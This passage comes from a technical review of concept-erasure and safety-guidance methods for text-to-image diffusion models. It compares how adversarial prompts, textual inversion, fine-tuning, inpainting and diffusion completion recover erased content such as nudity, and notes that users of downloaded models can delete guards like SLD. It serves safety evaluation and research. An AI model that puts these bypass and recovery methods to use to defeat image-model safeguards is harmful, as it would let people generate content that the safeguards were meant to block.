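AdvUnlearn is the only single method that resists all four sets well. It trains on adversarial prompts, and Kusumba and colleagues point out that these come from the same kind of attack as UnlearnDiffAtk, so its 16.94% may make it look more robust than it is. The training takes 24 hours and makes ordinary images somewhat worse. FID rises from 18.92 to 21.64 and the CLIP score falls from 26.38 to 24.83, compared with 20.62 and 25.96 under SAFREE.

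Adding SAFREE to EraseFlow lowers UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 33.89% to 24.57%, although SAFREE alone hardly stops this attack. So a text filter that is weak by itself can still help protect a model with edited weights. On the other three sets, EraseFlow leaves almost nothing for SAFREE to block.

The prompt sets are small, except for MMA-Diffusion, which has 1,000 prompts. Ring-A-Bell has 79, so EraseFlow's zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The I2P column uses only 142 of the 4,703 prompts, and the bare model produced nudity for 133 of them, so this selection is much harsher than I2P as a whole. Kusumba and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk to derive another 142 prompts from I2P, but the rates in that column don't fit a total of 142. SAFREE's 85.59%, for example, matches 101 out of 118 but no whole number out of 142. Their success rate counts only prompts that originally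 produced unsafe images, so they may have dropped 24 prompts for which the bare model produced no nudity. That would also explain why the bare model scores exactly 100%.

The results also call for caution because the researchers are comparing their own method with its rivals. They trained the UCE and ESD models themselves, and they report EraseFlow's results from the best-performing stage of its training. SAFREE and UCE have identical rates on MMA-Diffusion, 378 out of 1,000 prompts, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Elsewhere, the paper swaps two methods' scores between tables. None of this is likely to explain the large gap between SAFREE and AdvUnlearn.

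They also used UnlearnDiffAtk to recover the styles of Van Gogh and Caravaggio, with 50 prompts for each. They measured how closely the recovered images resembled the bare model's imitations, on a scale where 100 means identical style features. The average score was 76.21 for UCE, 70.03 for SAFREE, 65.43 for EraseFlow and 47.29 for AdvUnlearn. They give no value for the bare model, so the scores rank the methods without showing how much of the style each one suppressed.

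### Why optimised prompts succeed more often

An optimised attack tries many variants of a request and keeps the best. Suppose each variant has a 2% chance of getting past a guard. A test with one variant per request gives a success rate of 2%, but an attacker who tries 100 independent variants has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. A real search can do better because it uses earlier results to choose later variants.

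The results also depend on which model the search runs against. Prompts optimised against the unguarded model may fail because the guard happens to block what they exploit, while a search against the guarded model can find prompts that the guard misses.

The I2P prompts are not optimised. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion craft their prompts using a text encoder, so these prompts aren't tailored to SAFREE or any other guard in the table. Kusumba and colleagues classify UnlearnDiffAtk as a *white-box* attack, meaning the attacker has access to the model's internals, but they don't state whether they ran it separately against each guarded model or reused one list of prompts for all.

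The attack success rate against SAFREE is 85.59%, compared with 28.2% in Yoon and colleagues' test on UnlearnDiffAtk prompts and 21.1% in Ahn and colleagues'. For MACE, a weight edit, Kusumba and colleagues report 72.81% and Yoon and colleagues 17.6%. The higher rates seem to come from separate runs of the attack, and the lower ones from a fixed list of prompts. If so, SAFREE lets through about a quarter of the prompts on a fixed list and about six in seven once the attacker can adapt them.

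Yoon and colleagues may themselves have mixed the two procedures. In their table, attacks succeed 76.1% of the time against ESD and 69.7% against the bare model, which would be odd if both models had received the same prompts. Ahn and colleagues measured only 29.6% for ESD.

### SLD and SAFREE in other tests

Yoon and colleagues also tested three presets of SLD, again with NudeNet as the judge.

| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
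|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| SLD (Medium) | 14.2% | 93.4% | 64.6% | 94.2% | 64.8% |
| SLD (Strong) | 13.1% | 86.1% | 62.0% | 92.0% | 57.0% |
| SLD (Max) | 11.5% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| UCE | 10.3% | 66.7% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 43.0% |

SLD gives little protection against adversarial prompts. Even at its Max setting, most of the P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts still work. SAFREE is clearly better on every set, though more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts get past it.

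Ahn and colleagues obtained similar rates for P4D, 92.0% with SLD and 40.0% with SAFREE. When they added EGLOCE to SAFREE, the rate fell to 36.0% with the usual three updates per step and to 26.7% with seven. More updates take longer and can leave visible artifacts.

SAFREE also makes attacks less successful on newer models, but how much depends on the attack. It reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion from 50.1% to 16.9% on SDXL and from 52.8% to 16.5% on Stable Diffusion 3. Ring-A-Bell still succeeded 43.0% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3, down from 64.6%.

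Absolute rates are hard to compare across papers, even for the bare model. On I2P, it scores 17.8% in this table and 93.66% in the EraseFlow comparison because the selections of prompts differ. Prompt selection is a less likely explanation for MMA-Diffusion, where the bare model scores 95.7% in this table and 55.20% in the EraseFlow comparison. The detector's threshold doesn't seem to explain that gap either. For EraseFlow, Kusumba and colleagues counted an image as nude when NudeNet's confidence exceeded 0.6. Kil and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which should flag fewer images, and still got 87.1% for the bare model. The gap may come from differences in software or in which body parts count as nudity.

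Comparing each guarded model with the unguarded model from the same paper is safer than comparing raw success rates across papers. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate by a relative 39% in Yoon and colleagues' test and 32% in Kusumba and colleagues'. These reductions are much closer to each other than the raw success rates with SAFREE, which were 58.5% and 37.80%.

### When a ruined image counts as safe

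These studies use NudeNet to classify each image as containing nudity or not. It may flag harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and it may pass images that have collapsed into noise. Researchers usually measure image quality on ordinary captions, so their scores don't reveal damage that occurs only with unsafe prompts.

The four-way rating from Kil and colleagues is meant to avoid both errors. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, assigns the categories, which for nudity are:

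- *Not relevant*: the image contains no person.
- *Safe*: a person is present and fully covered.
- *Partial*: some sensitive areas are exposed, but without full nudity. Swimsuits and lingerie belong here, and so does a topless person wearing something below the waist.
- *Full*: the image shows clear, explicit nudity.

The safety rate is the share of images rated safe or partial, so an image without a person doesn't count as a success, whether it is noise or a well-rendered landscape.

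The EBSG paper tested its own method and several others on four sets of nudity prompts and scored the resulting images with NudeNet. The table shows two of the sets, the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 151 from P4D. RECE is a closed-form weight edit, and Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) is a newer form of guidance that the paper combined with SAFREE.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell: full | Ring-A-Bell: not relevant | Ring-A-Bell: NudeNet | P4D: full | P4D: not relevant | P4D: NudeNet |
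|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 50.6% | 3.8% | 63.3% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 88.7% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 13.9% |
| SLD (Max) | 31.6% | 11.4% | 49.4% | 25.8% | 6.6% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 11.4% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 29.1% |
| SAFREE and SGF | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| EBSG | 2.5% | 1.3% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |

The problem is clearest with RECE. It matches SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell by NudeNet's count and produces no full nudity. But nearly half of its images contain no person, so its safety rate is 54.4%, compared with 83.5% for SAFREE and 96.2% for EBSG.

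When NudeNet classifies the images, SAFREE with SGF has the lowest rate on all four sets, and SAFREE alone beats EBSG on three of them. Under the four-way rating, EBSG has the highest safety rate of the training-free methods on every set. On the two sets not shown in the table, full nudity appeared in 1.4% of EBSG's images and 4.9% of SAFREE's for UnlearnDiff, and in 15.4% of EBSG's and 20.2% of SAFREE's for MMA-Diffusion.

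Collapsed images don't explain this second change, because few of SAFREE's images were irrelevant. How partial nudity is counted probably matters more. On MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet flagged 42.5% of EBSG's images, though only 15.4% showed full nudity and almost all the rest counted as successes. Someone who wants no exposed bodies might reasonably prefer SAFREE on this set. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that the two judges can disagree because their standards of severity differ.

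For SGF on P4D, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of the images, while the vision-language model rated 25.8% as fully nude. One of the two must be misclassifying many images. According to Kil and colleagues, NudeNet also helps to control this combination during generation, which could give the combination an advantage when NudeNet scores the images.

On UnlearnDiff, the four-way rating gives SLD's Max preset and SAFREE the same safety rate, 87.3%, even though NudeNet flagged 42.3% of Max's images and 14.8% of SAFREE's. SLD's weaker presets do badly by either measure. Under Weak, 73.4% of the Ring-A-Bell images showed full nudity, compared with 50.6% without any guard, and NudeNet's count rose as well. The cause is unclear. With Medium on the same prompts, Kil and colleagues again found more nudity than in the unguarded model, but Yoon and colleagues found a small improvement.

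Strengthening SLD's correction can ruin its images. In a stress test on sexual content, Kil and colleagues removed the software's cap of 1 on SLD's correction factor and set the safety scale to 500. With the other settings taken from Max, 85% of the images were irrelevant.

### Other kinds of harm

The choice of judge matters even more outside nudity. Kil and colleagues tested 60 I2P prompts for each of seven harmful concepts, using Q16, a classifier for offensive images, as the yes-or-no judge for all but sexual content. On self-harm, Q16 flagged 13.3% of SLD Max's images, the lowest share for any method, and 55.0% of EBSG's. Yet EBSG had the higher safety rate, at 58.3% compared with 5.0% for SLD Max. When SLD Max had to suppress all seven concepts at once, 70% of its images for self-harm prompts were irrelevant.

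Averaged over the seven concepts, the safety rate was 35.0% for the bare model, 39.5% for SLD Max, 54.5% for SAFREE and 73.6% for EBSG. EBSG did worse than its average on illegal activity, where its safety rate was 46.7% and another 38.3% of its images were irrelevant. It needs about 11 U-Net passes per step, so an image took 14.0 seconds, compared with 8.7 for SAFREE and 2.6 for the bare model. However, EBSG with 10 steps was faster than SAFREE with 50 and still had a higher safety rate.

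Metaphorical prompts remain difficult to guard against on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. For the MJA prompts, the average safety rate was 26.0% without a guard, 32.8% with SAFREE and 51.0% with EBSG.

The new judge also makes errors. Twenty people rated 400 images, and Kil and colleagues compared the majority rating with the judge's for the 328 images that had at least three votes. The two agreed on 62.2% of images across the four categories, and on 82.6% when safe and partial were combined. For sexual content, the figures were 83.7% and 93.0%. The judge overuses the "full" category, since people agreed with only 32 of its 85 such ratings. But they agreed with all 79 of its "not relevant" ratings, which indirectly supports the finding about RECE. The support is indirect because the images in this study came from the bare model, SAFREE and EBSG.

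The four-way rating improves on a yes-or-no detector, but the same researchers designed both the rating and EBSG, the method that does best on it. They also used the best settings they found for each I2P concept, so EBSG's lead may be smaller on new prompts than on I2P.

### What an attack can show about masking

One successful prompt shows that the model can still produce the concept from text, but because automatic judges make errors, a person should first check that the image really shows it. EraseFlow's 0.60% on MMA-Diffusion means six successful prompts out of 1,000, and anyone who learns one of them may be able to reuse it.

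EraseFlow also illustrates that failed attacks are weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to draw a concept. I2P, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion had success rates of at most 2.80% in eliciting nudity from the edited model, but UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it for a third of the prompts.

A successful attack on a model with edited weights and no other guard shows that those weights can still produce the concept. A training-free intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so an attack's success rate measures only how well the guard works. EBSG's 2.6% full-nudity rate on P4D, for example, is evidence that its guard works well, at least against prompts that nobody had optimised to defeat it.

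## What editing the weights adds, and who can switch an intervention off

The main reason researchers give for editing the weights is that someone who controls the program can remove an intervention that runs during generation, whereas an adversarial prompt has to get past the intervention while it is still running.

### Hosted and downloadable models

On a hosted service, the operator runs the code, so users can't delete SLD's safety term or stop SAFREE from filtering their prompts. Someone who downloads a model runs the code themselves. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that such a user can bypass SLD by deleting the lines that implement it. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out unsafe images, and by August 2022 there was a tutorial on how to remove it in five seconds.

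In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) proposed ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which edits the model's weights and so leaves no separate safeguard for users to delete. For this reason, they consider the edited weights safe to distribute. They claim that nobody can circumvent the edit, even with access to the weights.

This argument works only if the unedited weights are unavailable. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are public, so anyone who wants an erased concept back can download them. Editing is therefore most useful when a developer does it before the first release. Even then, being unable to switch the edit off doesn't show that the concept is gone.

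Users of a hosted service can't switch off either kind of intervention, so its effectiveness depends on how well it resists their prompts. In Kusumba and colleagues' comparison, UCE resisted prompts no better than SAFREE. The operator may also want an intervention that is easy to reverse. The operator can run a training-free guard for some requests and not others, and can change its list of terms without making a new model. To undo a weight edit, the operator has to keep a copy of the original weights.

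### ESD: negative guidance as a training target

ESD uses two copies of the U-Net. One copy, with weights θ*, stays frozen, while training adjusts the other copy's weights θ until

ε_θ(z_t, c) ≈ ε_θ*(z_t) − η · (ε_θ*(z_t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t))

Here c is the embedding of the concept's name and η is the strength of the edit. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The bracket contains the same direction that SLD subtracts during generation, so ESD trains the network to make roughly the same correction itself. ESD needs no pictures of the concept. In each of 1,000 updates, the copy being trained partly denoises an image using the concept's name as the prompt, and the frozen copy makes its two predictions for that unfinished image.

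Suppose the original network predicts 0.10 for one number in its output without text and 0.50 with "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. If training reaches this target and leaves the prediction without text at 0.10, guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.40) = −2.90 instead of the original model's 3.10, so the word "nudity" steers the picture away from nudity.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names, because its effect depends on the name appearing in the prompt. ESD-u changes everything except cross-attention, so it can also suppress nudity that a prompt doesn't mention. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Thirteen people also looked at imitations of five modern artists and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to be the artists' own work. The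 average rating was 3.21 for the unmodified model, 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD-x.

A stronger edit does more damage. With η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% of the nudity but reduced the accuracy by 34%.

### UCE: a new matrix in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace training with a formula. UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. For each old matrix W_old, it looks for the new matrix W that minimises

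Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum covers the set E of concepts to erase. It gives each concept c_i the output that a stand-in c_i* used to have, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty text for "nudity". The second sum covers the set P of concepts to preserve and keeps their outputs as they were. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that fits a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

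W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

For ten kinds of object, erased one at a time, UCE lowered a classifier's average accuracy on the target from 78.2% to 2.6% and left its accuracy on the others at 79.8%. With ESD-u, accuracy was 12.6% on the target and 63.2% on the others. Churches were especially hard for ESD-u, which tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. UCE was less effective than ESD-u at removing nudity and about as effective as ESD-x.

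### Why an edit may only redirect

UCE's objective changes what a word maps to and contains no term for what the rest of the network can draw. *TRACE* (2025) proves that if an edit gives a word exactly the keys and values of its replacement in every cross-attention layer, the edited model produces the same distribution of images as the original model with the word replaced in the prompt. (This also requires that replacing the word leave the other tokens' embeddings unchanged, which CLIP doesn't guarantee.) A perfect edit of this kind could therefore do no more than a program that swaps words in the prompt before generation.

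Gong and colleagues showed that other inputs can still reach the old destination. Suppose text embeddings have only two numbers, "nudity" is (1, 0), the empty text is (0, 1), and the original matrix returns every embedding unchanged. Gong and colleagues use a version of UCE with a small penalty on changing the matrix. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and no concepts to preserve, the edited matrix turns an embedding (a, b) into approximately

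(0.09a, 0.91a + b)

"Nudity" now gives (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the output for the empty text. But the input (11, −10) gives (1, 0), which is the old output for "nudity" apart from rounding. The edit left a small part of the old response, and this input amplifies it and cancels the rest. If the edit had reduced the 0.09 to zero, no input could have produced (1, 0).

In the real model, one input has to work for all the key and value matrices at once, so the match is only approximate. Gong and colleagues calculate the best input c′ by minimising

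Σ_i ‖W_i,new c′ − W_i,old c‖²

where i runs over the matrices and c is the embedding of "nudity". The UCE model drew landscapes or other unrelated pictures for the word "nudity" and nude images for c′. The image network had clearly kept its knowledge of nudity. As with textual inversion, there may be no prompt that produces this input.

RECE, Gong and colleagues' edit, adds the input found by the search, c′, to the list of concepts to erase, calculates new matrices and searches again. In a five-round test, only the inputs from the first three rounds produced nudity. Gong and colleagues stop after three rounds because more would damage other images. But RECE and UCE change only 2.23% of the U-Net's weights, so a failed search doesn't show that the remaining weights can no longer produce nudity.

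The search also carries over the model's associations with the word it starts from. For the prompt "nudity", a detector found 90 exposed body parts in 60 images, and 89 of them were female. On I2P, RECE reduced the count of female body parts from 204 to 8, but the count of male body parts only from 56 to 10.

PARSE shows that making an intervention permanent doesn't necessarily remove the concept. Saving its fixed projection into the weights would prevent users from switching it off, but the new model would generate the same images as the original does with the projection applied at inference, and the same prompts would still bypass it.

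Sometimes a concept returns without any special input. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested edited models on prompts that had produced no forbidden content with the benchmark's fixed starting noise. Changing only the noise brought the concept back in up to 55% of the images.

### What later fine-tuning brings back

People who download a model often train it further. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this undoes a weight edit. They applied seven edits to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each edited model on related but different concepts. For example, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of images from the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 models that still showed the erased content, before and after the extra training. EraseDiff edits the weights by fine-tuning, and MACE combines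 a closed-form edit with fine-tuning.

| Edit | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

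The training pictures didn't include the erased celebrities, so the model can't have learned their faces from those pictures. ESD's rise from 14.4% to 95.0% is therefore strong evidence that the faces had stayed in the weights. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 steps of extra training were enough to bring some of them back. The effect was smaller for the character Iron Man, who reappeared in at most 36.7% of images after any of the seven edits.

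UCE barely changed, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because it maps the target directly to a more general concept. Its result for unsafe content is weak evidence of stability, since the edit had removed little of that content to begin with. The redirection was stable for celebrities and objects, but that doesn't mean the concepts were removed, since Gong and colleagues generated nude images with a UCE model. UCE was also among four edits that sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane".

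Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear model and conclude that an erased concept inevitably returns to some extent whenever the directions of the new training overlap with those of the concept. I don't think their bound establishes this, because it depends on the smallest overlap, which is zero if any training direction has no overlap with the concept. Their experiments are better evidence, though they cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on academic benchmarks.

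A different training schedule may also undo edits that survived these tests. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), George and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on a sequence of concepts that started close to the erased one and moved further away, and the erased content returned for every method they examined.

Fine-tuning can therefore reverse an edit by accident. A training-free guard isn't stored in the weights, so it is easier to remove deliberately but less likely to be lost through fine-tuning. Further training could still weaken it, for example by changing how the U-Net responds to the terms that SLD uses.

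### What edited weights reveal

A weight edit can also reveal which concepts the publisher erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, a program that identifies them by comparing the edited model with its public original.

In the two-number example, subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a matrix that turns (a, b) into approximately (−0.91a, 0.91a). The result depends only on a, which points to (1, 0), the embedding of "nudity". TRACER applies the same idea to every matrix that changed. It encodes each word in a large vocabulary, picks the word that best accounts for the change, and then picks the word that best accounts for the rest. It stops when the best remaining candidate no longer stands out clearly.

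On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER recovered the exact set of erased objects from every model edited with UCE, with between one and 20 objects erased. For models edited with ESD, it recovered the exact set every time with one or three objects erased and 94% of the time with five. It took seconds and generated no images. When UCE had erased five objects, a search that compared images from the original and edited models found only 36.6% of them, even though Deng and colleagues gave it the number of erased objects.

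TRACER needs the original weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concept. Anyone with the original weights can already generate the concept, so TRACER only helps them learn which concept the publisher erased. This matters if, for example, the publisher erased people who had asked for privacy. On a hosted service, the list of blocked terms stays on the server, while a downloadable guard such as SLD contains its list in plain text.

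This result isn't evidence that edited models keep the concept, because the change in the weights could reveal which concept was targeted even if the edit had destroyed all the model's knowledge of it.

### Cost and damage to other images

Gong and colleagues compared the two families on nudity. In this table, FID measures how much images generated from everyday captions differ from those the unmodified model generates.

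| Method | Exposed body parts on I2P | FID | CLIP score | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 646 | – | 31.33 | – |
| SLD (Medium) | 354 | 2.60 | 30.95 | None |
| ESD-u | 121 | 3.73 | 30.45 | 3,720 s |
| UCE | 186 | 1.82 | 31.26 | 1.2 s |
| RECE | 66 | 2.82 | 30.95 | 3.4 s |

UCE removes more nudity than SLD's Medium preset and changes ordinary images less. RECE removes far more and damages ordinary images about as much as SLD does. Training-free methods look worse in this comparison, but SLD is the oldest of them, and later ones such as ActErase did much better in the tests reported in their own papers.

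An edit takes time once, while a guard usually adds time to every image. SAFREE added about 3 seconds per image in Yoon and colleagues' timing test. At that rate, its added time matches ESD's hour of training after roughly 1,200 images, and UCE's edit takes less time than SAFREE adds to a single image. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed. Newer guards may be faster. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that generating an image with its guard takes 3.99 seconds, which is faster than with SLD, SAFREE or SAeUron on the same machine and only slightly slower than with the unmodified model. The guard uses a small detector that needs 120 training samples per concept.

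UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little damage to image quality (FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09), but at 500 artists FID reached 72.40 and the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 21.06. Kim and Qi list a later closed-form method, EMCID, that can make over 1,000 edits at once.

Average scores on everyday captions can miss damage to related concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one object affected 24 others. When they redirected "English springer" to the empty text, the model also got worse at other dog breeds but hardly changed for unrelated objects, except bell cotes and oboes, which it had drawn poorly from the start. Of the redirections that still erased the target, those to a closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel, did the least damage. Redirecting to a synonym did even less damage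 but left the target largely in place.

Erasing nudity can impair a model's ability to draw people. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows three edited models, including AdvUnlearn, that fail to draw a person for the prompt "A person". The problem isn't limited to weight edits, since ActErase had a similar one when it suppressed several harms at once. But an edit affects every prompt, whereas a guard that acts only when it detects the concept, such as Concept Corrector, leaves other images unchanged.

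### Using both together

Editing a model's weights can remove what a training-free method relies on, so combining the two may not help. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), adding training-free methods to an edited model improved results on violence only marginally and made results on nudity worse.

The ESD example suggests one possible reason. After the edit, the prediction for "nudity" is −0.30. If an adversarial prompt still gives 0.40 and the prediction without text is 0.10, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 2.35. With "nudity" as a negative prompt inside the bracket, the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.40 − (−0.30)) = 5.35. The edit has reversed the word's direction, so subtracting its prediction pushes the picture towards nudity.

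Guards that get their information from elsewhere may combine better with edited models. Adding SAFREE made EraseFlow more resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk, and adding EGLOCE, which relies on CLIP, made RECE more resistant. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance* proposes replacing the negative prompt with an embedding that represents the concept in the edited model. This improved protection against both violence and nudity at the same fidelity to the prompt. The same embedding made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a harmful image. The new guard works because the edited model still responds to the concept, though no longer to its original name.

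## Probes that give the model more than a prompt

Someone who can run a model's code can give it more than a prompt, such as an image with a missing region, a latent that another model has partly denoised, or extra noise at every step. Lu and colleagues tried all three on the same set of edited models to find out whether editing the weights had removed a concept or only broken the link between the concept and its name.

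### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal by their effect on P(x), the probability that a model generates the image x without a prompt. Avoidance leaves P(x) about the same for pictures of churches, for example, but the word "church" no longer leads to them. Destruction lowers P(x) for those pictures, possibly to almost nothing. The word may still steer the latent in the old direction, but pictures of churches are no longer likely there, so the model produces something nearby.

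After avoidance, a signal that points to churches without using the word should bring them back. After destruction, such a signal should fail.

The experiments cover seven weight edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD. *Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse. It takes 500 pictures of the concept and changes the weights so that the noise predictions for them get worse, usually for 60 steps. *Task Vector* first fine-tunes a copy of the model on 500 pictures, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

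θ_new = θ − 1.75 · (θ_tuned − θ)

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.20 to 0.22, the weight in the edited model is 0.20 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.165. The seventh edit, STEREO, searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them.

Each model had been edited to remove one of 13 concepts. Ten were kinds of object: tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, airliners, garbage trucks, churches, parachutes, chainsaws, golf balls, cassette players and French horns. The other three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. An image classifier identified the objects and CLIP similarity measured the styles, so the percentages below cover only the objects.

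Lu's team trained ESD for 200 updates, while Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000, so the results may make ESD look weaker than it is. The shorter training still suppressed the objects almost completely with ordinary prompts.

### Searching for an input that works

The first two probes look for a better text input. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt, and textual inversion fits an embedding to 100 pictures of the concept over 3,000 steps. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

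| Edit | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

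The edits differ by less than five percentage points with ordinary prompts, but by about 70 with textual inversion. Textual inversion recovers the concept most easily from the three edits that change only cross-attention (UCE, ESD-x and RECE), as expected under avoidance. It recovers about half as much from ESD-u, which changes the other layers, as from ESD-x.

Textual inversion is a useful check on RECE's stopping rule. In the nudity test, RECE's search found nothing more after three rounds, but textual inversion still recovers the erased objects in most images.

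The probes recover almost nothing of the concepts erased by gradient ascent, but the method also does a lot of damage to the rest of the model. Accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. This damage can't explain the whole effect. If gradient ascent had only made the model worse at everything, the erased objects should still have appeared about half the time, as unrelated ones did.

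A better objection is that the images from gradient ascent may be deformed versions of the object that the classifier no longer recognises. With ordinary prompts, these images have the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept of all seven edits (24.3, compared with 22.4 for UCE and 19.6 for STEREO). Deformed images would fit the definition of destruction, in which guidance still works but the result is degraded. They would be less satisfactory if the aim were to stop a model from drawing a particular person, because a viewer might recognise a distorted face that a classifier misses.

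Lu and colleagues see a general trade-off in which edits that resist attacks better also harm other images more. Of these seven edits, the three that best withstand textual inversion also have the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts.

### Handing over part of a picture

The next two probes give the model part of an image and no specially designed text. In the *inpainting* probe, the edited model receives a picture of the erased object with a white square in the middle and has to fill in the square. In the *diffusion completion* probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model runs the rest.

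| Model | Inpainting: object recognised | Inpainting: CLIP score of the filled area | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 77.7% | 29.5 | – | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
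| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The inpainting percentages are very weak evidence of retained knowledge. The model fills a square of 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, which is only 19% of the area. Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP scores on the filled square alone, because the rest of the picture would have inflated them. They describe no such precaution for the classifier, which they evidently ran on the whole picture, including the 81% they had supplied. This would explain why even gradient ascent scores 61.7%. Running the classifier on the pictures with the square left white would test this. If it still recognised the object in 60% of them, the models' inpainting would have added very little to the percentages.

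The CLIP scores avoid this problem and suggest a different ranking. STEREO does best, and ESD-u does better than gradient ascent. But the differences are small compared with the standard deviation within each method, which is 2 to 3 points.

Completion is more informative because every edited model starts from the same kind of partial image, so differences in the results must come from the models. After five steps, UCE turns the partial image into the erased object in 42.7% of cases, while gradient ascent does so in 1.1%. The partial image is therefore not enough to produce the object without a contribution from the edited model, which UCE can make and gradient ascent can't.

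A success after the longer start is weaker evidence that the edited model still knows the concept. Concept Corrector first checks its images after 10 of 50 steps because unwanted content is often visible in the estimated picture by then. At the ten-step handover, the latent may therefore already contain a rough church that the edited model only has to preserve. STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten, which could mean that it keeps some knowledge of the objects or that it is good at cleaning up a picture that already shows one.

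### Adding noise and steering with a classifier

Another probe gives the model the original prompt but changes the sampler. The sampler described in the section on activations adds back only noise that the network has predicted. Many others add some fresh random noise as well, and the noise probe adds more than usual:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t + √|1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − η · σ_t²| · ε_θ + η · σ_t · ε

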